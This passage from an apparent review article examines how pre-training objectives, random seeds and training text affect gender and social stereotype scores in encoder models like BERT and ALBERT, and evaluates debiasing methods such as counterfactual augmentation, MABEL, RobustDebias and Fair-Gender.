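| RoBERTa-base | None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | None | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT-base | SOP | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ALBERT-large | SOP | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.01 |

The differences were statistically significant in 57 of the 63 classifiers, with 41 rating the male versions higher and 16 the female versions. But they were small, and even ALBERT-large changed its rating by less than two points on average. In every family, the larger encoder was more biased.

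Jentzsch and Turan argue that the bias comes mainly from pre-training, because changing the gendered words in the fine-tuning data usually made little difference. For ALBERT-large, however, balancing that data lowered the bias from 0.86 to 0.16 when they tested only pronouns.

This ranking of the model families conflicts with the other comparisons. RoBERTa is less biased than BERT here but looked more biased under AULA. ALBERT is the most biased here but had the lowest scores for "he" and "she" in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Even if the objectives caused all these differences, the results would be inconsistent on whether NSP or SOP makes a model more biased.

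ALBERT's high scores may also have little to do with SOP. Because its layers share their weights, ALBERT-large has 17 million parameters, while BERT-large has 340 million. Among the 63 classifiers, the less accurate ones tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of −0.48. A less stable classifier might change its rating after any change of wording, gendered or not. Swapping neutral words, such as "film" and "movie", would provide a baseline.

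Different encoders can also develop the same bias when fine-tuned on the same task. For a 2026 master's thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour fine-tuned seven encoders to detect toxic comments. All seven wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women. The fine-tuning data is a plausible common cause, though the thesis measured only correlations.

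### Similar patterns inside the models

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained probes to extract gender information from the vectors of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Jina, an encoder for document search. All four models showed a similar pattern: the amount of information the probes could extract fell over most of the network, to below the level for a network with random weights, then peaked in the final layer. BERT was trained with NSP, ALBERT with SOP and RoBERTa with neither, so these extra tasks do not seem to change the overall pattern much. However, the probes measured gender information rather than stereotypes.

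### Missing comparisons

No published stereotype comparison appears to include either ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3. Comparing these two accurate modern encoders would contrast MLM with RTD, but they also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training text. It would be better to compare the French encoders that Antoun and colleagues trained on the same text. Their ModernBERT and RoBERTa designs both use MLM, so the gap between those two would show how much bias scores can differ without a change of objective. The RTD model's scores would have to differ from both by clearly more than that to suggest that the objective matters.

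## What controlled training runs show

Released models differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the objective from their stereotype scores. Training new models that differ only in the objective would avoid this problem, but no published experiment appears to have done exactly that and measured stereotypes. The closest is Ettin, a set of model pairs in which one model was trained with MLM and the other with CLM. Two other projects, one that changed only the random seed and one that changed only the training text, help in judging Ettin's results.

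### What a fair test needs

Models trained with different objectives should have the same architecture, size and tokenizer, and should learn from the same text in the same order. Matching the amount of training is harder, because causal language modeling (CLM) yields more than three times as many predictions from the same text as masked language modeling (MLM) with 30% masking. A good experiment would compare the models both after the same amount of text and after the same number of predictions.

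Comparing objectives under identical settings can also be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one objective may be too high for another. Researchers should therefore put equal effort into tuning each one.

Each objective also needs several training runs, because chance affects the result. In Touchent and de la Clergerie's study of CLM detours, the vectors of the CLM-detour model differed from those of the MLM model by about 56.5%. But the vectors of two MLM models trained with different seeds also differed, by 49.7%. Without the comparison between seeds, the whole 56.5% would have looked like an effect of CLM.

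The stereotype test has to suit every objective in the comparison. One way to do this is to fine-tune all the encoders with the same new head. Researchers should also report how well each model has learned the language, because a model that has learned very little can look unbiased.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured how much bias varies when the recipe stays the same. They trained the smaller BERT 25 times, for two million steps each. Only the random starting weights and the order of the text differed between runs. They then tested each model for gender bias:

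1. Freeze the encoder, and train a small network on its vectors to link pronouns to the people they refer to. Do this five times with different seeds.
2. Run the network on Winogender, which has 720 sentences about 60 occupations.
3. For each occupation, calculate how much more readily the network links it to female pronouns than to male ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between these 60 figures and the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

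A correlation of 0 means that the network's choices don't follow the actual gender balance of the occupations, and 1 means that they follow it perfectly. The correlation averaged 0.42 across the 25 models but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy hardly varied (62.6% ± 1.2 points). Equally accurate copies of BERT could therefore range from barely to strongly stereotyped. Some of the variation came from training the small network, but a large part came from pre-training.

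A range of 0.6 across 25 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.15. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by about 0.17 on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ between two objectives at the usual 5% level, an experiment would need roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{0.15}{\delta}\right)^2$$

training runs for each objective. That is about 4 runs for a difference of 0.3, 9 for a difference of 0.2 and 36 for a difference of 0.1. This is a rough estimate, and it ignores the extra uncertainty from testing only 60 occupations.

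Most comparisons of objectives have trained each model only once. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, for example, found gaps of 0.5 to 7.6 points between objectives on CrowS-Pairs, averaged over all its models. Those gaps can't be compared directly with seed variation measured in Winogender correlations, which are on a different scale, so it is unclear how many of them exceed that variation. CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues, also has a limited number of test pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of about 2.5 points before counting variation between seeds.

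### Detecting an effect despite the noise

Sellam and colleagues also showed how to find an effect despite this variation. They trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Comparing each model with its own earlier version largely cancelled out the differences between seeds.

The researchers developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to test whether the drop could be due to chance. It draws 25 models at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, does the same with the 60 occupations, and then recalculates the difference in bias. The p-value is the share of 1,000 such draws in which the difference has the wrong sign, which was 0.001 here.

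They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. The correlation was lower again, at 0.19, but the improvement over the 50,000-step version was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). It would have looked significant if they had ignored the limited number of occupations (p = 0.005), and nearly significant if they had ignored the differences between seeds (p = 0.053). The new models also had at most 20 hidden tokens per text, whereas the originals had up to 80, so the text was not the only difference. Even with 25 runs per method, an experiment can fail to settle a modest difference between two ways of pre-training.

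### The Ettin models

*Seq vs Seq* describes six pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an MLM encoder and a CLM decoder, which reads from left to right. The two models in each pair used the same text, tokenizer, architecture and learning rate. Most pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens, but the largest trained on a third of that because of limited computing power. Encoder training masked 30% of tokens, then 15% in the final phase.

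The researchers compared their models with others of similar size to check that the shared recipe didn't favour one objective. The encoders generally matched or beat ModernBERT, and the decoders generally matched or beat other models with public training data. These results make a serious imbalance less likely, though they don't prove that the settings were equally good for both objectives.

They then trained each finished model on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens, or about a third of that at the largest size. The decoders now predicted each masked token from the vector one place to its left, as GPT-BERT does. The effects of the first objective persisted. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3% on MNLI before the switch and 89.4% after it, while the decoder scored 88.2% before and 87.6% after.

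### The pronoun test

*Seq vs Seq* includes a short case study of gender bias. It uses about 240 Winogender sentences, half of those with male or female pronouns, chosen so that male and female stereotypes are equally common. Working out whom each pronoun refers to was too difficult for most of the smaller models, so the researchers had the models choose the pronoun instead. Encoders filled in a masked pronoun; for decoders, the choice was the pronoun that gave the sentence the lowest perplexity.

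These two methods are more comparable than they look. For a pronoun $w$,

$$p(w \mid \text{other words}) = \frac{p(\text{sentence with } w)}{\sum_{w'} p(\text{sentence with } w')}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate pronouns. If the versions have the same number of tokens, picking the most probable sentence therefore amounts to picking the most probable pronoun given the words on both sides, which is what the encoder does.

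The table shows how often each model chose each kind of pronoun, in per cent. The published chart doesn't label the smallest shares, so the female shares below 8% are 100% minus the other two shares.

| Parameters | Encoder: male | Female | Neutral | Decoder: male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 60 | 1 | 39 | 84 | 2 | 14 |
| 32 million | 50 | 3 | 47 | 81 | 4 | 15 |
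| 68 million | 51 | 9 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 150 million | 46 | 6 | 48 | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| 400 million | 69 | 8 | 23 | 54 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 billion | 60 | 16 | 25 | 54 | 16 | 30 |

*Seq vs Seq* concludes that MLM encourages neutral pronouns, and that both objectives produce a strong male bias, slightly stronger in decoders. This is true of the averages and of the four smaller sizes, but in the two largest pairs the encoders chose more male pronouns and fewer neutral ones than the decoders. The shorter training of the 1-billion-parameter pair can't explain this reversal, because it also appears in the 400-million-parameter pair, which was trained on the full amount of text. In that pair, the encoder chose male pronouns 15 percentage points more often, over three times the standard error from sampling 240 sentences. But each model was trained only once, so the reversal could be due to the random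 seed.

The smaller encoders and decoders differed mostly in how often they chose neutral rather than gendered pronouns. When the smallest encoder and decoder chose a gendered pronoun, both chose a male one about 98% of the time. At 32 million parameters, the encoder did so 94% of the time and the decoder 95%.

The test also doesn't measure stereotypes about particular jobs, only a general preference for men, because it doesn't report which pronoun went with which occupation. Suppose one model always uses "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, and another picks "she" or "he" at random. Both would get the same score, because both would choose male pronouns half the time.

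### A hint of stereotyping in the accuracy scores

The same study has figures that bear more directly on stereotypes, although the researchers don't use them this way. They ran Winogender's original task, in which a model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. There are 240 sentences with female pronouns and 240 with male ones. In half of these 480 sentences, a guess based on the usual gender of the occupation gives the wrong answer. *Seq vs Seq* reports accuracy on this half separately, so the accuracy on the other half follows from

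$$a_{\text{fits}} = a_{\text{female}} + a_{\text{male}} - a_{\text{against}}$$

where $a_{\text{fits}}$ is the accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and $a_{\text{against}}$ the accuracy on those that go against it. A model that relies on stereotypes should do better on the sentences that fit. For the largest decoder, the accuracies were 56.7% with female pronouns, 55.4% with male pronouns and 52.1% against the stereotype. That makes 60.0% on the sentences that fit, a gap of 7.9 points.

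The table gives this gap for all the models, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Encoder (MLM) | Encoder switched to CLM | Decoder switched to MLM | Decoder (CLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 32 million | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| 68 million | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 150 million | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 400 million | 1.3 | 3.8 | −0.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
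| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The decoder had a larger gap than the encoder at every size, and the switched models' averages fell in between. One would expect this pattern if CLM made models rely more on stereotypes than MLM does.

The evidence is still weak. Each gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the sentences are independent, so only the largest decoder's gap and perhaps one other can be distinguished from chance. Six differences in the same direction would be unusual by chance, but the models aren't independent tests because they were trained on the same text and tested on the same questions. Many of the smaller models also scored close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

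Another possible explanation at the larger sizes is that the encoder is better at the task. The 400-million-parameter encoder got 70.3% of all the sentences right, compared with 55.3% for the decoder. A model that can follow the grammar can rely less on the occupation to guess the answer. If so, MLM would have made the encoder more accurate without weakening the associations it had learned between gender and occupation.

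### Objective or reading direction?

The Ettin pairs can't separate the effect of the objective from that of reading direction. Switching the objective doesn't help, because the direction changes with it. The two models in each pair also differ in the number of predictions and the presence of mask symbols.

Two extra models could separate these effects. The first would read from left to right like the decoder but predict only masked tokens, as MLM does. If its stereotype gap were close to the decoder's, reading direction would be the likelier cause. The other would read in both directions but predict the token at every position, like ELECTRA's all-tokens version, to test the effect of the number of predictions.

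Anyone could already run a more informative version of the pronoun test on the released models, using the 236 checkpoints of each model saved during training. Recording the choices for each occupation separately at each checkpoint would show whether stereotypes appear earlier or grow stronger under one of the objectives.

### Small models as a cheap test bed

Training a BERT-sized model takes more than 500 GPU-hours on current hardware, so few researchers can do dozens of runs. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) asked whether models that need much less compute could stand in for BERT in bias research. They used models from the BabyLM Challenge, which are trained on 100 million words or fewer.

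Each model's bias score was the average of its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet results, and its performance score was the average of three tests of grammar and world knowledge. The correlation between the two scores was 0.833 among nine BabyLM models and 0.753 among 16 standard models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The groups are small, so the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.4 to above 0.9. In both groups, however, models that performed better tended to show more stereotypical bias, as Nadeem and colleagues had found.

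A new objective could change a stereotype score just because the model learns more or less overall. Researchers could check for this by comparing models at points in training where they perform equally well.

The researchers chose LTG-Baseline, a BERT-like encoder that is cheap to train and passes over its text 20 times. They applied existing methods of reducing bias to both LTG-Baseline and BERT, and found that the resulting changes in bias and performance were closely correlated between the two models (0.981). This figure somewhat overstates the match, because it is calculated for the combination of bias and performance that matches best, using only about eight variants of the methods.

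### Changing the text and keeping the objective

Trhlik and colleagues then trained LTG-Baseline from scratch on different versions of the BabyLM text. The text suits these experiments because male terms (2.07% of words) are twice as common in it as female terms (1.03%). And although much of it is meant for children, 3.39% of its sentences are toxic or hateful, a higher rate than in a reconstruction of BERT's training text.

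When trained on the original text, the model picked up bias early, then its bias score levelled off while its performance kept improving. So the link between performance and bias across models doesn't mean that bias keeps growing as long as a model learns. Trhlik and colleagues don't describe this run entirely consistently, though, since they also credit gender balancing with preventing a "steady growth" in bias.

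The table summarizes the runs on altered text. All of them used MLM, and the comparisons cover the same 140,000 training steps, so a model with a larger corpus got no extra training.

| Change to the text | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that has a gendered term | Clearly lower | Slower progress, then close to the original |
| Control: duplicate the same number of random sentences | Slightly lower | Similar drop |
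| Delete toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Control: delete the same number of harmless sentences | Much less change | Similar drop |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Randomly change the gender or race of people in the text | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

Adding gender-swapped sentences made the corpus 59% larger, but the first control run shows that repetition alone accounts for little of the drop in bias. The second control run shows that losing text when toxic sentences are deleted also accounts for little of the drop. The last two changes in the table had no controls of their own.

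Surprisingly, rewriting toxic sentences helped much less than deleting them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3, the language model that did the rewriting, may have added its own style and biases. A simpler possible explanation is that they instructed Llama to keep the meaning of each sentence, so it may have kept the stereotypes and only made the wording more polite. Deleting a sentence removed its stereotype as well.

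They repeated the gender-balanced run with four seeds and found only minor variation, which seems to conflict with the large differences between copies of BERT. The difference is probably partly due to the measure, since an average over thousands of varied test items is steadier than a correlation over 60 occupations. Balancing the text may also have reduced the variation, as the range of bias correlations among the copies of BERT fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 after extra training on swapped text. Four seeds on balanced text may therefore underestimate how much bias varies on ordinary text.

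### What it would cost to test objectives the same way

A run of LTG-Baseline takes about 30 GPU-hours. If the variation between seeds were the same as for BERT, detecting an effect as large as that of the swapped pronouns would take about 14 runs for each objective. Comparing two objectives would take 28 runs, or about 840 GPU-hours, not much more than the 700 that Trhlik and colleagues used for their whole study. The same experiment with BERT would take at least 14,000. Trhlik and colleagues changed only the text, but researchers could use the same set-up to compare MLM with span masking, RTD or first-character prediction on identical text.

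Results from small models might not hold for large ones. In Ettin, the difference between MLM and CLM on the pronoun test reversed somewhere between 150 million and 400 million parameters. Trhlik and colleagues see their method as a way to find promising ideas that researchers then have to confirm at full size, and they tested it only on methods for reducing bias.

Researchers could also use the 25 public copies of BERT, training each for another 50,000 steps with a new objective and, separately, for 50,000 steps with ordinary MLM on the same text. Comparing the two versions of each copy would remove much of the variation between seeds, and each version would need only 2.5% as many steps as the original training. However, a brief change of objective may be too weak to undo what a model has already learned. The largest Ettin decoder's stereotype gap fell only from 7.9 to 6.7 points after about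 17 billion tokens of masked training. Even if the experiment found no effect, the new objective might produce a less stereotyped model when used from the start.

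## Objectives designed to reduce bias

Researchers designed most of the objectives described so far to make training more efficient or models more accurate. Other researchers have tried to reduce stereotypes directly, which they can do in three ways. They can change the training text, as Trhlik and colleagues did when they balanced a small model's corpus. They can change the finished model, for example by erasing from its vectors the directions that a classifier uses to predict gender. They can also change the loss so that it penalizes the model for treating groups differently.

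Nearly all studies of losses designed to reduce bias start with a model that has already been pre-trained, such as the released BERT, and train it a little further. They can therefore show whether a loss weakens stereotypes the model has already learned, but not whether using the same loss during pre-training would keep a new model from learning them.

### How a penalty changes what training rewards

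In the nurse example, the corpus has "she" 80% of the time, so the MLM loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 80%. Adding a copy of every sentence with the pronoun swapped makes the corpus even and moves the lowest point to 50%, with no change to the loss function. A researcher could instead keep the text and add a penalty for preferring either pronoun:

$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q) + \lambda\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

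where $q$ is the probability of "she" and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the best value of $q$ is about 66%, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is about 53%. It never quite reaches 50%, because the text still pulls the other way. The model also predicts the real text slightly worse, with an MLM loss of 0.546 nats at 66% compared with 0.500 at 80%.

A penalty this crude would also make the model less likely to predict "he" when the text has introduced the nurse as Mr Alvarez. The published methods are more selective. Most combine a new loss with balanced text, so it helps to know first how much balanced text reduces bias by itself.

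### Swapped words and more dropout

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps the gendered words in a sentence, so that "the man who pioneered the church" becomes "the woman who pioneered the church". *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang et al., 2020) trained BERT-large from scratch for a million steps on Wikipedia text that included both versions.

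Webster and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias by increasing dropout, a method that requires no information about gender. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's values at each training step, usually to prevent overfitting. BERT's normal rate is 10%. They trained the released BERT-large for another 100,000 steps with 15% dropout on its attention weights and 20% on its other internal values. They reasoned that interrupting attention might weaken associations between words.

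| Measure | Released BERT-large | More dropout | CDA from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference: gender correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity: gender correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Occupations from biographies: gender slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gendered completions after nouns such as "poetess" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gendered completions after first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
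| Coreference accuracy (F1) | 93 | 88 | 92 |

In the first five rows, a value of 0 means no link with gender. The first three rows compare the model's behaviour after fine-tuning with the share of women in each occupation. In the similarity test, for example, a model with no such link would rate "A nurse is walking" equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". The next two rows count how many of the model's highest-ranked words for a blank depend significantly on gender.

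Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) hardly helped with first names, which its list of word pairs didn't include. Webster and colleagues then swapped names beginning with A to M for names of a random gender. Gendered completions fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names, but only from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z. Some of the benefit therefore spread to names that weren't swapped.

The dropout result is somewhat uncertain because Webster and colleagues picked the settings that gave the lowest bias and compared the resulting model with the released one, not with one trained for 100,000 more steps at normal dropout. In ALBERT, adding dropout lowered the coreference correlation from 0.50 to 0.21 but raised the number of gendered completions after names from 3.1 to 3.9.

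More recently, Hossain and colleagues applied counterfactual data augmentation to released models during continued pre-training. On their pronoun measure, where 0 is an even split, BERT-base's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she" and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". Accuracy at classifying film reviews stayed at about 92%.

These are very large drops, but the training closely matched the test. For each pair of pronouns, Hossain and colleagues selected about 3,200 sentences containing a pronoun from the pair and one of the test's 60 occupations. They added a swapped copy of each sentence and trained on the whole set for 200 epochs. They trained a separate model for each pair, so no single model achieved both scores. The experiment shows that continued training can remove an association between words chosen in advance, but it doesn't show how far the effect extends to other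 words.

### MABEL: making paired sentences equivalent

In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) continued BERT's training with a loss that compares whole sentences. They used sentence pairs in which the first, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. They kept pairs with at least one gendered word and made a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. Training takes less than eight hours on one GPU.

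The loss has three parts. A contrastive term asks the model to match each premise to its own hypothesis:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}^{(i)} = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(p_i,h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j \left(e^{\text{sim}(p_i,h_j)/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(p_i,\hat{h}_j)/\tau}\right)} + \text{the same for the swapped pair}$$

Here $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the vectors of a premise and its hypothesis, $\hat{h}_j$ is a hypothesis with its gendered words swapped, $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The alignment term asks for equal similarity before and after the swap:

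$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\text{sim}(\hat{p}_i,\hat{h}_i) - \text{sim}(p_i,h_i)\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the premise is "The woman changes the patient's bandage" and the hypothesis is "She is caring for someone". If their similarity is 0.9, but only 0.7 in the male version, this pair contributes 0.04. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.95\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AL}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$

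Only the alignment term directly requires equal treatment. The contrastive term counts the swapped hypothesis as a wrong answer, so it rewards the model for telling the male and female versions apart. It still seems to help, since removing either term raised the gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 50.8 to about 54. Every version in that comparison used the swapped sentences, so the balanced text may account for part of the improvement.

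| Test | BERT-base | MABEL |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender: stereotype score | 60.3 | 56.9 |
| StereoSet, gender: language-modelling score | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender: stereotype score | 57.3 | 50.8 |
| Inference: neutral answers where gender gives no clue | 87.9% | 97.7% |
| Coreference, harder set: advantage on stereotyped sentences | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Coreference, easier set: advantage on stereotyped sentences | 12.5 | 3.4 |
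| GLUE | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The improvement on CrowS-Pairs is about 17 of the 262 gender pairs. The inference and coreference results are more persuasive because He and colleagues measured them after fine-tuning. But MABEL has some advantage on the inference test, since its extra training used sentence pairs from the same kind of task. BERT trained on the same extra sentences with an ordinary loss would be a fairer comparison.

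The MLM term is needed to measure bias meaningfully on StereoSet. Without it, the stereotype score fell to 51.1, close to the ideal of 50, but the language-modelling score also fell, from 84.6 to 55.8. He et al. explain that the original word-prediction head no longer fitted the changed encoder. The encoder was still usable, as it gave 97.6% neutral answers on the inference test after fine-tuning with a new head.

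### RobustDebias: training on the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group of sentences has little influence. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[\ell_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $g$ is a group of training sentences and $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the loss on sentence $x$. Suppose the nurse sentences form two groups, one for each original pronoun. A model that gives "she" 80% has a loss of 0.22 nats on the first group and 1.61 on the second. The larger loss is as small as possible at 50%, when both are 0.69. Robust training would therefore remove the preference without any change to the text.

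This depends on the groups. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, do not divide sentences by pronoun. Their method, RobustDebias, continues the training of a released model on sentences made from templates about gender, race and religion:

1. Hide the word for the social group, such as "dads" in "What do you think of middle aged dads?"
2. Use a small extra network to sort the sentences into six groups according to the encoder's vectors, giving more weight to rarer types of bias.
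3. In each group, average the six largest MLM losses.
4. Use the highest of these averages as the loss for the batch.

In symbols, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_g \frac{1}{6}\sum_{x \in \text{top}_6(g)} \ell_\theta(x)$$

Gandhi and colleagues also describe the last step as averaging the hardest examples from every group, so it is unclear which version they ran. Either way, concentrating on the hardest examples could give more weight to sentences that call a nurse "he" than to those that call a nurse "she". But a sentence can also be hard because its words are rare, so a high loss does not always indicate a stereotype.

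The study has a good baseline, the same model trained on the same sentences with the ordinary average loss. The table shows StereoSet results.

| Model | Stereotype score: ordinary loss | RobustDebias | Language-modelling score: ordinary loss | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 52.3 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 54.9 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
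| ALBERT | 62.4 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 |

Stereotype scores fell without a loss of language ability, so broken heads don't explain the drop. For BERT, CrowS-Pairs scores fell from 57.7 to 52.3 on gender, from 62.4 to 56.7 on race and from 65.0 to 50.9 on religion. This is some of the best evidence that changing only the loss can lower measured bias, although it comes from extra training, not pre-training from scratch. The number of runs is unclear because the study mentions both a single fine-tuning run per method and an average over five seeds.

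The benefit also depended on the mixture of sentences. When Gandhi and colleagues added more sentences about age, body type and disability, BERT's StereoSet score under RobustDebias rose from 52.3 to 56.5, and its CrowS-Pairs score on religion rose from 50.9 to 62.9. Both scores were still better than with the ordinary loss. This weakness is important because robust training is supposed to protect small groups.

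In the reported results, RobustDebias is best or second best on almost all measures when compared with four other debiasing methods. On the race category of CrowS-Pairs, however, its score of 56.7 is the furthest of the five from the ideal of 50.

### Fair-Gender: staying close to the original model

The third approach penalizes bias directly and adds a term to limit the damage to the model. *Bridging the Fairness Gap* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing a gendered word and a neutral one, such as "she" and "boss", and then rewrite them for the other gender. It kept the least toxic 60% and filtered out sentences that seemed poorly suited to the smaller model. Its method, Fair-Gender, then trains a released model for four passes over the remaining sentences.

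For each pair, the method describes how close the male and female versions are to sentences about every neutral word, and penalizes any difference:

$$\mathcal{D}(x) = \text{JSD}\left(R_{\text{female}}\,\|\,R_{\text{male}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the pattern of closeness, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns. If there were only two neutral words, and the female version had a 70/30 split between "nurse" and "boss" and the male version a 30/70 split, the penalty would be 0.08 nats. The debiasing loss $\mathcal{L}_b$ adds up these penalties, averaging each sentence's with those of similar sentences. The full loss is

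$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_b + \lambda\,\text{MSE}(H_{\text{new}}, H_{\text{old}})$$

where the second term is the average squared difference between the new and original models' internal vectors. It does a similar job to MABEL's MLM term by keeping the vectors close to what the existing head expects. If $\lambda$ is too high, though, the model cannot change enough to lose the stereotype.

| Model | StereoSet stereotype score | Language-modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
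|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 → 55.3 | 84.2 → 85.3 | 57.3 → 50.4 |
| ALBERT | 63.6 → 59.1 | 90.7 → 91.3 | 56.9 → 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | 53.7 → 53.5 | 71.8 → 72.2 | 55.0 → 50.5 |

All these scores concern gender. BERT's accuracy on three GLUE tasks stayed the same or improved, and removing the second term lowered both accuracy and the combined StereoSet score. Yu and colleagues give BERT's combined score as 74.9, but its two parts give about 76.2, so the published figure is either wrong or was calculated differently. RoBERTa's stereotype score on StereoSet barely changed, and its improvement on CrowS-Pairs amounts to about 12 pairs.

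### Other benchmarks and other groups

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) retested CDA and dropout on three benchmarks and three kinds of bias. It applied both during additional training on Wikipedia, whereas Webster and colleagues had trained with CDA from scratch. The table gives the results for BERT-base. On SEAT, which compares vectors, a score of 0 means no association.

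| Test | Original | CDA | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: StereoSet | 60.3 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| Gender: CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| Gender: SEAT | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Race: StereoSet | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.1 |
| Race: CrowS-Pairs | 62.3 | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| Race: SEAT | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Religion: StereoSet | 59.7 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Religion: CrowS-Pairs | 62.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 |
| Religion: SEAT | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

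The gains on gender are much weaker than those of Webster and colleagues, and SEAT scores got worse. This may be because training started from a model that had already learned the stereotypes, or because the tests were different. Self-Debias, the most reliable method in the survey, compares a model's normal predictions with those it makes after a prompt that encourages bias, and suppresses the words that the prompt makes more likely. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot make a fine-tuned classifier fairer.

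Meade and colleagues also checked for damage to language ability, since such damage can lower a stereotype score by itself. The damage from CDA seems to depend on the extra text and training. In their test, BERT's language-modelling score fell only from 84.2 to 83.1. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) trained for many passes over news commentary, and the score fell from 79.9 to 68.4. It fell only to 78.7 when they had a larger model add context to the swapped sentences and discarded the 30% for which BERT's uncertainty was highest.

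The same study lists a language-modelling score of 51.7 for MABEL, far below the 84.8 that MABEL's developers reported. Random guessing gives 50, so the most likely cause is a mismatched word-prediction head, as in the version of MABEL without an MLM term. Parihar and colleagues give no explanation. The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores for MABEL in the Fair-Gender study are identical to the original ones, so they were probably copied rather than replicated.

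A later comparison had more encouraging results for gender than for race or religion. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) ranked debiasing methods by their StereoSet and SEAT results on up to seven models. For gender, the original models ranked last, behind both CDA and dropout. For race and religion, no method statistically significantly improved average SEAT results, and on race the original models tied for the best SEAT rank. They did not include MABEL, RobustDebias or Fair-Gender.

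### Does the improvement survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning could reveal a stereotype that the original head had only hidden, or teach the model a new one. Webster and colleagues tracked accuracy and gender correlation while fine-tuning BERT-large to judge sentence similarity. In general, the correlation grew as the model learned the task, but it stayed lower in the models trained with CDA or extra dropout. Freezing the first 16 of 24 layers lowered it further in the dropout model, with little loss of accuracy.

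MABEL's results on inference and coreference also show that the encoder had changed, because the models were still less biased after fine-tuning replaced the original head. However, there is reason for caution, since Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used probes and found that some debiasing methods made gender easier to extract from the vectors.

The improvement nearly disappears on real biographies. CDA and dropout did not reduce the gender slope when Webster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations. MABEL halved the overall accuracy gap between men and women, from 1.19 to 0.60 percentage points, but reduced the typical gap within an occupation only from 14.4 to 13.2. The gap within occupations is a better measure of stereotyping, because gaps in favour of men in one job and women in another can cancel out in the overall figure.

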